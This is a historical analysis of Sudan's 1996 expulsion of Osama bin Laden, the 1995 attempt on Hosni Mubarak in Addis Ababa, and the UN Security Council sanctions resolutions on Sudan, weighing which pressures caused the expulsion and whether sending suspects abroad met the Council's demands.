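# Sudan's 1996 expulsion of Osama bin Laden, and whether pushing a harbored actor to a new haven counts as success

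## Al-Qaeda in Sudan and the 1995 attempt on Mubarak's life

Osama bin Laden, the Saudi founder of al-Qaeda, lived in Sudan from 1991 until May 1996, when the Sudanese government, under UN sanctions and pressure from several other states, made him leave. He flew to Afghanistan. No court or foreign government took custody of him, and from Afghanistan his organization bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 and carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The case gives reason to question whether governments that press a state to stop sheltering someone should count the person's departure as a success.

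A harbored actor is a person, a group or, in principle, an AI system that operates from a state's territory with that state's protection or tolerance. A haven is a territory where such an actor can live, organize and prepare with little interference. A change of government in Khartoum made Sudan a haven, which bin Laden used for about five years.

### Bashir, Turabi and the invitation

On 30 June 1989, Lieutenant General Omar al-Bashir overthrew the elected government of Sadiq al-Mahdi. *Hassan al-Turabi, Osama bin Laden, and Al Qaeda in Sudan* (Taylor and Elbushra, 2006) attributes the coup largely to al-Mahdi's failure to settle the place of Islamic law in the state and to make peace in the south, where civil war had gone on for decades. Bashir held the presidency, but much of the regime's direction came from Hassan al-Turabi, a jurist with degrees from London and the Sorbonne who had led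 the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood since 1964 and founded the National Islamic Front party in 1985. The officers jailed Turabi for some months along with the other party leaders, yet members of his party sat in the cabinet, and he became a central figure in the government after his release.

Turabi had ambitions beyond Sudan. Around 1990 he founded the Popular Arab and Islamic Conference, a series of gatherings in Khartoum where he tried to unite Sunni and Shia militants against common enemies. Delegates came from armed Islamist groups across the Arab world and from the Palestine Liberation Organization, Hamas and Hezbollah. In 1991 his deputy said that their work inside Sudan was done and that their duties now lay abroad.

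Bin Laden was an obvious recruit for such a programme because he had spent the 1980s raising money and volunteers for the Afghan war against the Soviet Union. In 1988 he and the Palestinian cleric Abdullah Azzam set up al-Qaeda ("the base") to keep the volunteers' organization alive for later wars. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2001 attacks, Turabi urged him in the fall of 1989 to move all of al-Qaeda to Sudan. Bin Laden agreed to help in the war against the southern separatists and to build roads. In return he could use the country as a base for worldwide business and for preparing jihad, by which he meant armed struggle in the name of Islam.

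The evidence for these terms is credible but limited. The notes to *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* cite a single US intelligence report for them, dated November 1996, six months after bin Laden left. The main witness for the invitation is Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese who worked as one of bin Laden's business agents before he defected, and who testified in a New York court in 2001. *Trying Usama bin Ladin in Absentia* reproduces and discusses Fadl's testimony about a meeting at the Farouk camp in Afghanistan. He said members there distrusted Turabi because of his Western education, and a senior colleague, Mamdouh Salim, had to vouch for Turabi's piety. The two sides' later conduct fits the account. Bin Laden's construction company built a highway from Khartoum to Port Sudan on the Red Sea. Taylor and Elbushra write that the government let him import goods duty-free, gave his associates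 Sudanese passports, and granted him rights to a million acres in the Gash River delta. They also mention a reported $5 million gift from bin Laden to Turabi and the Front. Their chronology relies on secondary reports, and they call their analysis speculative.

Bin Laden's agents began buying property in Sudan in 1990, while he went home to Saudi Arabia. When Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, he offered the monarchy an army of volunteers. The royal family declined, let US troops in, and took away his passport when he protested in public. He left in April 1991 on the pretext of attending a religious gathering in Pakistan, and reached Sudan later that year. By 1994 the Saudi government had frozen his assets and revoked his citizenship, so Sudan was hosting a man whom his own country would not take back.

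### What al-Qaeda was in these years

In Sudan, al-Qaeda was both a business group and an armed network, and the two shared staff. It already had committees for military affairs, finance, politics and propaganda, and an advisory council, or *shura*, of bin Laden's inner circle. Bin Laden added many companies in Khartoum. Finance officers and senior operatives used their company posts as cover for buying weapons, explosives and technical equipment. Salim, under the name Abu Hajer al Iraqi, ran an investment company and made procurement trips from western Europe to the Far East. Offices and charities in Cyprus, Zagreb, Sarajevo and Baku moved money to fighters in Bosnia and Chechnya, among other places.

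Bin Laden used this money and reach to gather allies. He created an "Islamic Army Shura", a coordinating council of al-Qaeda leaders and representatives of groups that remained independent, and he enlisted members from a dozen countries, from Morocco to Oman. Most of these allies cared about fights at home, in countries such as Egypt and Algeria, while bin Laden's own cause was war on the United States.

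Al-Qaeda also ran training camps in Sudan. In December 1992, bombs went off at two hotels in Aden that US troops used on their way to Somalia, and some members of the Yemeni group reportedly responsible had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Sudan. Al-Qaeda set up a cell in Nairobi, which sent weapons and instructors to the Somali warlords fighting US forces. The instructors later boasted that their help had led to the downing of two US Black Hawk helicopters in October 1993, but nobody has shown how much the training mattered. The 9/11 Commission warns against applying the label "al Qaeda operations" too freely to this period, since many of the people involved were bin Laden's peers or clients, not his subordinates. Al-Qaeda mounted no major attack of its own until 1998.

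Washington knew only part of this at the time. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* reports that US files from the early 1990s described bin Laden chiefly as a source of money. In 1993 the CIA noted that he had paid to train some Egyptian militants in Sudan. The State Department put him on a visa watchlist after it designated Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism that year, which carries economic sanctions. US intelligence did not learn of al-Qaeda's part in Somalia until 1996. When the CIA formed a unit to follow bin Laden that same year, its managers planned it as a terrorist-finance team. In August 1996, three months after he left Sudan, the CIA's *Osama Bin Laden* (1996) was still subtitled "Islamic Extremist Financier". The officials who dealt with Khartoum over bin Laden therefore mostly thought of him as a rich donor. The Security Council acted against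 Sudan over a separate matter, the attempt on Mubarak's life, which Egyptians had carried out.

### Addis Ababa, 26 June 1995

President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt flew to the Ethiopian capital for a summit of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union. A team of gunmen attacked him after he arrived. Mubarak survived and returned to Cairo within hours.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed the Egyptian Islamic Group (al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya), one of the two main armed Islamist organizations in Egypt. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later bin Laden's deputy, led a faction of the other, Egyptian Islamic Jihad. *Security Council Calls on Sudan to Extradite Suspects in Attempted Assassination* (1996), a United Nations press release on the Council's debate, summarizes the investigators' findings. The group had deployed nine men in Addis Ababa. Two died in the attack, and security personnel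 killed three more in a shoot-out five days later. Another three were held in custody, and one escaped. The operation's two main leaders were in Khartoum.

The man who escaped and the two leaders appear to be the three suspects whose extradition Ethiopia then requested. The total of eleven plotters given in the Sudanese reply supports this. The notes to the journal article *Sudan and the assassination attempt on President Mubarak in June 1995* (2018) name the suspects as Mustafa Hamza, Mohammed Siraj, and a man known as Izzat or Yassin, and add that most of those involved used aliases.

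Ethiopia's case against the Sudanese state rested mainly on statements by the three prisoners. They said that their leaders lived in Khartoum, that the plotters had conceived the attack and received their orders there, and that Sudan Airways had flown the weapons to Addis Ababa. They also said that nearly all their passports came from Khartoum. Ethiopia gave members of the Security Council videotapes of the interviews. Mohammed (1996), in *Letter dated 10 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Ethiopia*, argued that any objective viewer would conclude from the tapes that the Sudanese authorities had been involved. Ethiopian officials also claimed that the weapons had travelled in a box addressed to Sudan's General Security Bureau, that the prisoners had worked on a farm their organization ran in Soba, a suburb of Khartoum, and that Sudan Airways had delayed a flight so the third suspect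 could board.

Khartoum denied the accusations. In *Letter dated 11 January 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, Yassin (1996) insisted that no leader, security body or individual from Sudan had taken part. Some of his objections are fair. The evidence came from men in Ethiopian custody, no court had tested it, and he asked whether they had spoken freely or seen a lawyer. Ethiopia had waited 32 days before asking for the suspects, and its request misspelled a name, placed a house in two distant districts, and included the detail that one man wore a Casio watch. Yassin wrote that a Sudanese committee had nonetheless circulated the particulars to police stations and border posts, searched houses, and checked passenger and hotel lists, but had found no trace of the first two suspects.

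Other parts of the reply are weaker. Yassin took the numbers on five of the attackers' Sudanese passports, which fell outside the official series, as proof of forgery, but someone inside a security service could also have supplied passports with irregular numbers. His only answer about the farm at Soba was that foreigners may lawfully do business there and that the government had no reason to suspect it. He conceded that someone bearing one of the third suspect's names had landed in Khartoum on a Sudan Airways flight from Addis Ababa. He said that Ethiopian officials had delayed the plane because of VIP traffic, that the man was an Ethiopian national, and that someone had smuggled him into Sudan to incriminate the country and then smuggled him out. But three weeks later, before the Security Council, he referred to all three suspects as Egyptians.

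The government replaced its interior minister and the heads of its internal and external security services, which is hard to reconcile with a complete denial. Ethiopia's ambassador described the dismissals as an attempt to satisfy his country without handing anyone over. According to a report by Sudan's own mission, cited in the 2018 article, a US diplomat told Council members in January 1996 that Khartoum was punishing the officials for their role in the plot.

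In Sudan Tribune's *On the 1995 attempted assassination of President Mubarak*, Turabi later recalled that young Egyptian jihadists came to Sudan because they thought Mubarak would be easier to reach in Ethiopia than at home, where he was well guarded. Turabi denied having met them but said that the man ranked just below him, whom he refused to name, had done so. This is an admission from the centre of the old regime, but Turabi had reason to resent his former colleagues after he fell from power in 1999.

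The US representative told the Security Council in April 1996 that the Sudanese authorities had known where the three suspects were before, during and after the attack. Reeves (2001) quotes this statement at length in *Khartoum's central role in the assassination attempt on Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak*. Reeves, an American campaigner against the Khartoum government, also accuses several senior officials by name, but his source for the names is anonymous. The 2018 article is more cautious, referring to alleged logistical and financial support from "some elements in Sudanese intelligence". The public evidence seems to support no more than that. People in the Sudanese security apparatus very probably helped the attackers, but it remains unproven whether Bashir or his cabinet approved the plan in advance.

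### Bin Laden's own part

The 9/11 Commission states without qualification that the attackers had been "sheltered in Sudan and helped by Bin Ladin". Its sources are more tentative. The note to that sentence in *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* cites a November 1997 FBI interview with Fadl and a February 1997 US intelligence report, whose title refers to "Possible Islamic Army Foreknowledge" of an Egyptian operation and to logistical and security assistance for the attackers. Both date from well after bin Laden left Sudan, and Fadl had stolen from him and then defected.

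Help of this kind is plausible. Bin Laden had paid to train Egyptian militants in Sudan, and Egyptian groups belonged to his council. But neither the UN summary of Ethiopia's findings nor the Security Council's January 1996 resolution mentions him, and nothing in the Commission's account suggests that he planned or ordered the attack. He was at most an accessory to a crime for which other men were wanted, and in 1996 no one was asking Sudan to try him for it.

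### Expulsion and surrender

A state that gives way to pressure over a harbored actor can expel or surrender that actor. Expulsion forces the actor to leave without placing it in anyone's custody, while surrender places it in the custody of another state or a court. Extradition is surrender for trial through a legal procedure between two states. Ethiopia requested the three suspects on this basis, under a treaty it had signed with Sudan in 1964. Rendition is the transfer of a suspect to another state outside extradition procedure, and it is also a surrender if the host consents. In 1998 the CIA rehearsed a plan in which Afghan tribesmen would seize bin Laden near Kandahar and pass him to an American plane bound for New York or an Arab capital. This would have been a rendition but not a surrender, because the Taliban, his hosts by then, would not have handed him over.

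Diplomats do not always distinguish expulsion from surrender. In 1998 the Saudi crown prince promised Washington that he would persuade the Taliban to "expel" bin Laden so that he could stand trial in the United States or elsewhere, which would be a surrender under the definitions above. In Sudan's case, however, the US ambassador, Timothy Carney, had instructions only to push for bin Laden's expulsion, the 9/11 Commission found, and he had no legal basis to ask for more, because no US grand jury indicted bin Laden until June 1998. Khartoum therefore faced two separate demands in early 1996. It was asked to extradite three Egyptians, whom it claimed it could not find, and to expel bin Laden, whose whereabouts were well known.

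## The pressure on Khartoum: UN sanctions and the measures of other states

The Security Council demanded only that Sudan hand over the three Egyptians and, in general terms, stop supporting terrorism. Individual governments demanded that bin Laden leave. The US State Department later linked his departure to the Council's resolutions, although the Council had adopted them for other purposes.

### The three resolutions

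Ethiopia first took its complaint to the OAU. On 11 September 1995 the OAU's conflict-prevention body called on Sudan to hand over the three suspects, and it repeated the call on 19 December. Sudan objected that Ethiopia held the OAU chair at the time and that nobody had invited Sudan to the September meeting. On 9 January 1996 Ethiopia asked the Security Council to act. Egypt, which had just taken one of the Council's rotating seats, went on to sponsor all three resolutions. According to the notes to *Sudan and the assassination attempt on President Mubarak in June 1995*, the Egyptian delegation drafted the January resolution with help from Ethiopia, the United States and Britain.

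The Council unanimously adopted resolution 1044 on 31 January 1996, calling on Sudan to act immediately to extradite the three suspects under its 1964 treaty with Ethiopia. The resolution also called on Sudan to stop assisting terrorist activities and sheltering "terrorist elements", and to treat its neighbours as the UN and OAU charters require. But the Council set no penalty and did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding sanctions once it finds a threat to international peace. It gave the Secretary-General 60 days to seek Sudan's cooperation and report back. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Botswana's ambassador pointed out that the draft proposed no measures against Sudan, and Russia's said that it did not seek to isolate the country.

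The Secretary-General sent an envoy to the region for two weeks from 18 February, and reported on 11 March that Sudan had not complied with the demand to hand over the suspects. The envoy had heard only accusations that Sudan supported terrorism. Ethiopia, Eritrea, Egypt and Uganda told him they had conclusive evidence that Sudan was helping armed groups on their soil, but would not show it to him for security reasons. Sudan replied that it was the victim of its neighbours' support for rebels. Its ambassador complained that the envoy had visited only four of Sudan's ten neighbours and had never met the prisoners in Ethiopia whose statements formed the basis of the case.

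On 26 April the Council adopted resolution 1054 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. This time it acted under Chapter VII, on the ground that Sudan's failure to comply was itself a threat to international peace. The demands in the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996) are almost those of January, but the Council now set a date. From one minute past midnight on 10 May, two weeks after the vote, all states were to do the following:

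- cut "significantly" the number and rank of staff at Sudanese embassies and consulates, and control the movements of those who stayed;
- restrict the entry and transit of members of the Sudanese government, its officials and its armed forces.

The Council also asked international organizations not to hold conferences in Sudan. The measures would last until the Council decided that Sudan had complied, and it would review the matter 60 days after they took effect.

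The Council adopted Resolution 1070 on 16 August, again by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It repeated its demands and decided that all states should refuse take-off, landing and overflight to aircraft registered in Sudan, or owned, leased or operated by Sudan Airways or the Sudanese authorities. Sudan had a further 90 days to comply before the ban could take effect.

None of the three texts mentions bin Laden. The clause on "terrorist elements" was broad enough to include him, and Khartoum later made use of this. In a letter of 31 May that the United Nations (1996) circulated, Sudan promised full compliance with resolutions 1044 and 1054 and reported that it had asked bin Laden to leave after "doubts raised by certain countries" about his links. It described him as a foreign investor who had entered under the 1991 investment laws.

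### Why the measures were weak

Resolution 1054 did Sudan little harm. The Council did not say how many Sudanese diplomats had to leave or which officials should be refused entry, so each government decided for itself. The Council also did not create a committee to monitor the measures, though it had done so for Iraq. In August it was still asking some states to report what they had done.

The Council had treated Libya much more harshly over a similar demand, imposing trade, arms and financial measures that had no equivalent in Sudan's case. In March 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two of its nationals suspected of attacks on airliners, the Council restricted the country's air links, arms supplies and diplomatic missions. In November 1993 it also froze some Libyan assets abroad and banned certain equipment for oil terminals and refineries (United Nations Sanctions Secretariat, *A Brief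 Overview of United Nations Applied Sanctions*, 1998).

The governments with most at stake were angry about this. Neither Ethiopia nor Uganda had a seat on the Council, but both spoke at the April meeting. Ethiopia's ambassador, Mulugeta Eteffa, called expediency the only victor of the day. He said that an arms embargo would have been one of the most appropriate steps, since Sudan supplied weapons to terrorists and needed weapons to suppress part of its own population. He also wanted to stop the international flights of Sudan Airways, which he accused of carrying terrorists and their arms. He argued that this would leave other airlines free to serve the country and would hardly affect ordinary Sudanese.

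Uganda's representative raised a grievance unrelated to Mubarak, accusing Sudan of arming and sheltering two rebel movements, the Lord's Resistance Army and the West Nile Bank Front. He said that one raid in February had killed more than 50 civilians and that the Sudanese air force had bombed Ugandan territory on 9 April. He too asked for an arms embargo.

The United States voted for the resolution but said the measures were not enough to change Sudan's conduct. South Korea's ambassador, who also voted in favour, called them "symbolic rather than substantive" and valued them as a warning that more could follow, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Sudan Act to Extradite Suspects in Assassination Attempt* (1996).

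Several Council members had insisted on mild measures, for different reasons. France did not want to damage the economy of one of the poorest countries in Africa. Chile objected that sanctions usually hurt the weakest people in a state rather than the guilty. Indonesia would have preferred a statement by the Council's president to any sanctions. China said that punishing Sudan before anyone had produced incontrovertible evidence would set a bad precedent.

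Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, accepted the demand that Sudan hand over the three suspects, provided that they were in the country. But he objected that the Council was also making abstract demands, such as friendly relations with neighbours, and that there was no way to measure compliance with them. Sanctions tied to such demands could therefore continue indefinitely, and each failure to comply would become an argument for harsher sanctions.

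Lavrov was right about the drafting. The Council could check whether a suspect had arrived in Addis Ababa, but the resolution gave no test for deciding when a government had stopped "facilitating" terrorism. The sanctions would also stay in place until the Council voted to end them, so any permanent member could prolong them with a veto. The vagueness helped states that wanted to keep pressing Sudan on matters other than the attempt on Mubarak. Lavrov suspected this, and said that the draft seemed intended to isolate Sudan. He explained that he let it pass only because it left individual states to carry out the measures. Russia might well have vetoed a mandatory arms embargo.

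Even Egypt seems to have preferred a mild text. Some diplomats reported that Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, had reprimanded the Egyptians for sponsoring a weak draft. This account comes secondhand from the notes to the 2018 article on the assassination attempt, so it deserves caution, but it fits what Egypt said in public. The Egyptian ambassador told the Council that anything that harmed the people of Sudan also harmed the people of Egypt.

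The Libyan case gives some reason to doubt that the arms embargo would have made Sudan hand over the suspects. By March 1998 the Council had reviewed its measures against Libya 18 times in six years, and each time it found no ground to change them. But Libya had been asked to give up its own nationals, while Sudan would have lost only three Egyptians and had far less money to withstand an embargo. Ethiopia's complaint that the Council never tested Sudan's resolve is fair, though nobody can say what a test would have shown.

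### The flight ban that never started

The ban on Sudanese aircraft in resolution 1070 never took effect. In July 2000, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had let Sudanese airlines resume business in Britain despite UN sanctions. Baroness Scotland, a British minister, replied that the aircraft restrictions "never entered into force", while the measures of resolution 1054 still applied (Hansard, 2000).

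The wording of the resolution made this outcome easy. Resolution 1054 had set a start date for its measures, so they took effect without further action by the Council. In paragraph 4 of *Security Council resolution 1070 (1996)*, the Council instead undertook to decide on a start date after 90 days, which meant mid-November 1996. The ban would not begin unless the Council made that further decision.

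Concern about the humanitarian effects probably explains why the Council did not take that decision. In the August debate, reported in the United Nations' *Security Council to Impose Aircraft Sanctions on Sudan in 90 Days* (1996), Indonesia warned that a ban aimed at international flights could also disrupt relief supplies inside Sudan. Russia complained that the sponsors had not considered the humanitarian consequences. The United States promised that relief would continue if the ban came into force. In January and February 1997 an expert, Claude Bruderlein, visited the area to study the likely impact. The UN's humanitarian department issued a note on his findings on 18 February, three months after the 90 days had run out.

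Members also disagreed about how much Sudan had already done. Britain acknowledged Sudan's efforts to distance itself from some of the groups it had supported, South Korea saw "positive steps", and the US representative dismissed these efforts as a "phoney" public relations campaign. Sudan's representative said that his country had expelled all the foreigners whom other countries suspected and again required Arabs and Africans to have entry visas. With members so divided, postponing the flight ban was the easy choice. The threat of a ban cannot have influenced bin Laden's expulsion, because the Council made that threat three months after he left Sudan.

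### Pressure outside the Council

Individual governments had been pressing Sudan for longer than the UN had, and some had stronger means. The US listing of Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993 already carried economic sanctions, which the UN never imposed. In February 1996 Washington withdrew its diplomats from Khartoum. *Diplomacy*, a 9/11 Commission staff paper on US policy before the 2001 attacks, gives security as the reason, so the withdrawal was probably not meant as a punishment. It still left Sudan more isolated. That same month, Sudanese officials began asking US officials what they could do to ease the pressure.

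The United States also expelled a Sudanese diplomat based in New York shortly before the April vote. Its delegate told the Council that two employees of Sudan's UN mission had been accomplices in a plot to kill Mubarak during a visit to New York and to blow up the UN building. Sudan's ambassador denied that his staff had any link to terrorists and said the United States had timed the expulsion to influence the vote.

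Saudi Arabia's measures targeted bin Laden himself. Besides freezing his assets and revoking his citizenship, the monarchy put pressure on his family. The 9/11 Commission writes that this "probably took some toll", which is a reasonable guess. Sudan had welcomed him as a wealthy investor and had less reason to keep him once his money was running short. Bin Laden also had reason to fear for his life in Sudan, where he had survived at least one assassination attempt. He blamed it on the Egyptian government, the Saudi government or both.

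Libya, itself under UN sanctions, also demanded that Khartoum stop sheltering armed Islamists who opposed the Libyan government. Sudan told bin Laden that it intended to comply. He then had to tell the Libyans in his organization that he could no longer protect them and that they must leave the country, and several broke with him in anger. The Commission regards this as a clear signal to bin Laden that he could not stay in Sudan much longer. It is also good evidence that Khartoum was already giving up militants to satisfy a neighbour, over a demand that the Security Council had never made.

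Sudan's relations with Egypt had been bad for years. Egypt had taken over the Halayeb triangle, a disputed border area, and Sudan had closed the Khartoum branch of Cairo University. Syria and Jordan, some of whose enemies Sudan was also sheltering, complained too. Eritrea and Uganda both broke off diplomatic relations with Sudan, Uganda in April 1995.

Some of Sudan's neighbours may have gone further than diplomacy. Sudan accused Ethiopian forces of large cross-border attacks on 17 and 23 March 1996, some alongside Sudanese rebels. Ethiopia called the charge baseless and an attempt to divert attention from the suspects. In August, Sudan's representative told the Council that Eritrea's president had openly offered armed support to any group trying to overthrow the government in Khartoum. These are Sudan's own claims, and it had an interest in presenting itself as a victim. But if even part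 of them is true, the government had more to fear from its neighbours than from limits on its officials' visas.

The pressure continued after bin Laden left. In November 1996 the Washington Post reported that the United States would send about $20 million in military equipment to Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda. A senior US official said the equipment was for the three countries' own defence.

### The effects inside Sudan

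The Commission writes that international pressure and strains in the world economy hurt Sudan's currency. It mentions this as a cause of bin Laden's own money troubles but gives no figures. Resolution 1054 can have contributed little to the currency's fall, because it contained no economic measures and had been in force for only nine days when bin Laden left. The US listing, the cost of the war in the south and Sudan's general reputation are more likely causes.

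The political effects are easier to document. After the attempt on Mubarak, the government dismissed its security chiefs. Brigadier Bakri Hassan Salih replaced Brigadier al-Tayeb Ibrahim Mohammed Khair as interior minister, Mohammed Ahmed Mustafa al-Dabi replaced Nafie Ali Nafie as head of foreign security, and Brigadier al-Hadi Abdallah replaced General Hassan Dahawi as head of internal security. In September 1995 the government also released Sadiq al-Mahdi, the prime minister Bashir had overthrown, along with 32 political detainees and 18 people convicted in political cases. The 2018 article describes these years as a turn from ideology to pragmatism by a regime that had come close to collapse.

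The Commission links these changes to bin Laden through the struggle between Bashir and Turabi. Bashir had never been wholly under Turabi's control. As foreign pressure grew, Bashir's supporters began to displace Turabi's, and the Commission writes that the attack in Addis Ababa "appears to have been a tipping point". If so, bin Laden was losing his patron, Turabi, as well as his money.

Turabi remained powerful until 1999, three years after bin Laden left. In a later dispute, the ruling party's leadership office voted down his plan for greater political freedom, but he took it to the party's larger council and won by 142 votes to 94. The evidence shows at most that in 1996 his side could no longer count on getting its way over foreign militants.

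### What caused the expulsion

The dates are the best check on claims about cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The United States lists Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism |
| By 1994 | Saudi Arabia freezes bin Laden's assets and revokes his citizenship |
| 26 June 1995 | Gunmen attack Mubarak in Addis Ababa |
| 11 September 1995 | The OAU calls on Sudan to hand over the three suspects |
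| Late 1995 | Sudanese and Saudi officials discuss expelling bin Laden |
| 31 January 1996 | The Security Council adopts resolution 1044, without penalties |
| February 1996 | US diplomats leave Khartoum; Sudanese officials ask how to ease the pressure |
| 26 April 1996 | The Council adopts resolution 1054 |
| 10 May 1996 | The diplomatic sanctions take effect |
| 19 May 1996 | Bin Laden leaves Sudan |
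| 16 August 1996 | The Council adopts resolution 1070 |

UN sanctions cannot have given Khartoum the idea of expelling bin Laden, because Sudan was already discussing it with the Saudis before the Security Council met on the matter. The 9/11 Commission found that the State Department and the CIA learned of these talks in late 1995, and that the US ambassador encouraged the Sudanese to go ahead.

The State Department's terrorism report for 1996, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *State Sponsors of Terrorism*, gets the order of events wrong. It places bin Laden's May removal after "three critical UN Security Council resolutions", but the Council adopted one of the three in August. Of the two adopted before he left, one imposed no penalty and the other had only just taken effect.

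A more defensible argument is that Khartoum feared what the Council might do next. In three months the Council had moved from a request to sanctions under Chapter VII, and Khartoum knew that members might propose an arms embargo or a flight ban at a review due in July. Expelling bin Laden beforehand would have been a sensible way to improve its case. Sudan's letter of 31 May supports this reading, since Sudan used it to report the departure to the Council within two weeks and to pledge compliance. But the letter is weak evidence of motive. Sudan would still have claimed credit at the UN if it had expelled bin Laden to please the Saudis or the Americans, and in the letter it attributed the decision to the doubts of "certain countries".

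The Council's most specific demand was for the extradition of the three suspects, and Sudan extradited none of them. This also makes it harder to argue that the Council played the main role in bin Laden's expulsion, because a government acting mainly out of fear of the Council would probably have made some progress on that demand. Khartoum may have hoped that bin Laden's departure would count as a substitute, but that would not explain why it chose him. Its dealings with Riyadh and Washington offer a better clue, because those governments had asked for his removal.

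The Commission's staff conclude that "diplomacy had an effect", and point to the Sudanese approaches that began in February 1996. The timing fits, but Resolution 1044 and the withdrawal of US diplomats came within weeks of each other, and either could have prompted the approaches. The Clinton Library's guide to US government papers on Sudan from the first half of 1996 lists the closing of the embassy, the two UN resolutions and the calls for bin Laden's expulsion as the main features of US dealings with Khartoum. Sudanese officials would have faced all of these at the same time.

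Saudi Arabia may have influenced the final steps toward bin Laden's expulsion more than the UN did. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that he left after a meeting in Jeddah between Bashir and King Fahd. The newspaper did not claim to know what the two men agreed, and the timing alone proves little. But the report is consistent with the talks of late 1995, and it suggests that the two governments were still settling the matter between themselves rather than through the UN.

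The attack on Mubarak and the hostility it brought on Sudan probably did most to make bin Laden's presence a liability, at a time when he was short of money and his patron was losing influence. American and Saudi pressure then led to a proposal to expel him. The Council's resolutions made delay riskier for Sudan and may have helped to fix the date, though it is quite possible that he would have left in 1996 without them. It remains uncertain how much weight Bashir and his colleagues gave to each source of pressure, since the accounts come mainly from foreign governments and from Sudan's public defence of its conduct.

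## Whether sending suspects abroad counted as compliance

On 21 April 1996, five days before the Security Council voted to impose sanctions, the Arabic newspaper Al-Hayat published an interview with a man in the Afghan province of Konar. He gave his name as Mustafa Hamza, one of the three suspects the Council had told Sudan to extradite. He said he had been in Afghanistan for eight months, that the Egyptian Islamic Group had attacked Mubarak without help from any state, and that Sudan was not sheltering the suspects. Two days later the London television network MBC showed a taped interview with him.

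Sudan's ambassador to the UN, Ali Yassin, sent the article to the Council and asked for a fact-finding commission. He argued that Sudan could not extradite people it did not have. The Council had assumed the three men were in Sudan when it ordered Sudan to hand them over, and it had not said what Sudan would have to do if they had left.

### The evidence that the suspects had left

Besides the interview, Yassin cited a declaration that the Islamic Group had issued in February, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 3660th Meeting* (1996), the verbatim record of the debate on 26 April. The group claimed that none of the attackers had been in Sudan before, during or after the attack. Yassin also cited a fax to a Paris radio station from a man calling himself Abu Hazim, who said that he had taken part and that there were two fugitives, not three.

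All these statements came from the attackers' side, which had good reason to protect a friendly government. Hamza's dates do not help Sudan much either. He said he reached Afghanistan eight months before the interview, which would be late August 1995, but Ethiopia had asked for the suspects in late July. Even if he told the truth, his date does not show where he was when the request arrived in Khartoum.

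Ethiopia's ambassador called the interview an insult to the Council's intelligence. Egypt's ambassador said a Sudanese newspaper had reported more than a month earlier that the three men would appear in different countries and declare Sudan innocent. The US representative, Edward Gnehm, accepted that Hamza was in Afghanistan but said Hamza had only recently arrived from Sudan. He accused Khartoum of smuggling all three suspects out.

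Some evidence suggests that other governments also believed Hamza was in Afghanistan. Yassin (1996), in *Letter dated 24 June 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, cited a magazine report that Egypt had asked Pakistan to press the Taliban to arrest him. An Afghan minister wrote to Khartoum that his government had searched for Hamza to hand him over, and that some reports placed him in Taliban territory. Yassin attached the minister's letter to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1996). It should be read with caution, because the Afghan government was at war with the Taliban and gained by linking them to a wanted man. Ethiopia thought Hamza's whereabouts at any given moment were beside the point. Mohammed wrote in July that Hamza lived in Sudan and that his wife and four children were still there.

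A later account by Turabi supports the charge that people in Khartoum knew where some of the plotters were. In an interview he recorded in 2010 for broadcast after his death, he said that Sudan's leaders met after the attack and that his deputy, Ali Osman Mohamed Taha, proposed killing two Egyptian plotters who had returned to Sudan. The meeting dropped the idea when Turabi objected, according to his account as summarized in Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's ex-VP was behind assassination attempt on Egypt president* (2016). Taha was Sudan's foreign minister when the case came before the Council. If Turabi was right, members of the government that reported finding no trace of the suspects had earlier discussed killing two of the plotters.

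Turabi is a poor witness, because he and Taha had been on opposite sides since 1999 and he used the same interview to clear himself of any part in the plot. Reeves's anonymous source, who said a senior official gave the fugitives transport and passports to reach Afghanistan, is even weaker. Together, the two accounts make it likely that Sudanese officials knew the plotters had returned and either let them leave or helped them to. Neither shows when the plotters left.

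### The Council's replies

According to the United Nations summary of the debate on 26 April, three governments replied that Sudan's argument would fail even if the suspects had left. Germany's ambassador, Gerhard Henze, said Sudan would still be bound by its obligation if it let them go abroad. Gnehm said a government that had sheltered the men was responsible for ensuring their return to Ethiopia for trial, and that any evasion would bring stronger measures.

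Britain's ambassador, Sir John Weston, said that if the men were still in Sudan, the government had to extradite them under its treaty with Ethiopia. If it had helped even one of them to leave, Weston said, it had to act immediately to bring about that man's extradition from wherever he was, for example by providing evidence.

Weston's version is the most practical, because it gives a host that does not have the suspects something to do. Sudan could have disclosed what passports the men used, when and how they travelled, and who received them. It claimed to have done some of this. El Fatih Erwa, who spoke for Sudan in the August debate, said an envoy had given Ethiopia all of Sudan's information on two of the suspects, and that Sudan had even supplied one man's boarding pass. He complained that Ethiopia then used the pass as evidence against Sudan. This is a difficulty for Weston's rule,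 because a host that gives useful evidence about a fugitive's journey may incriminate its own officials.

Other members read the demand more narrowly. France's ambassador said the Council was requiring Sudan to try to extradite the suspects if they were on its territory, and that asking for more would be inappropriate. Indonesia's ambassador also said Sudan could extradite only people who were in Sudan. Both countries still voted for the resolution.

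The wording supports either reading. The Council demanded "immediate action to ensure extradition" of three suspects "sheltered in Sudan". The word "ensure" suggests Sudan had to get the men to Ethiopia wherever they were. But the phrase "sheltered in Sudan" makes their presence there part of the demand, and the Council did not say what would follow if they were elsewhere. In August it simply repeated the demand by referring to the earlier resolutions.

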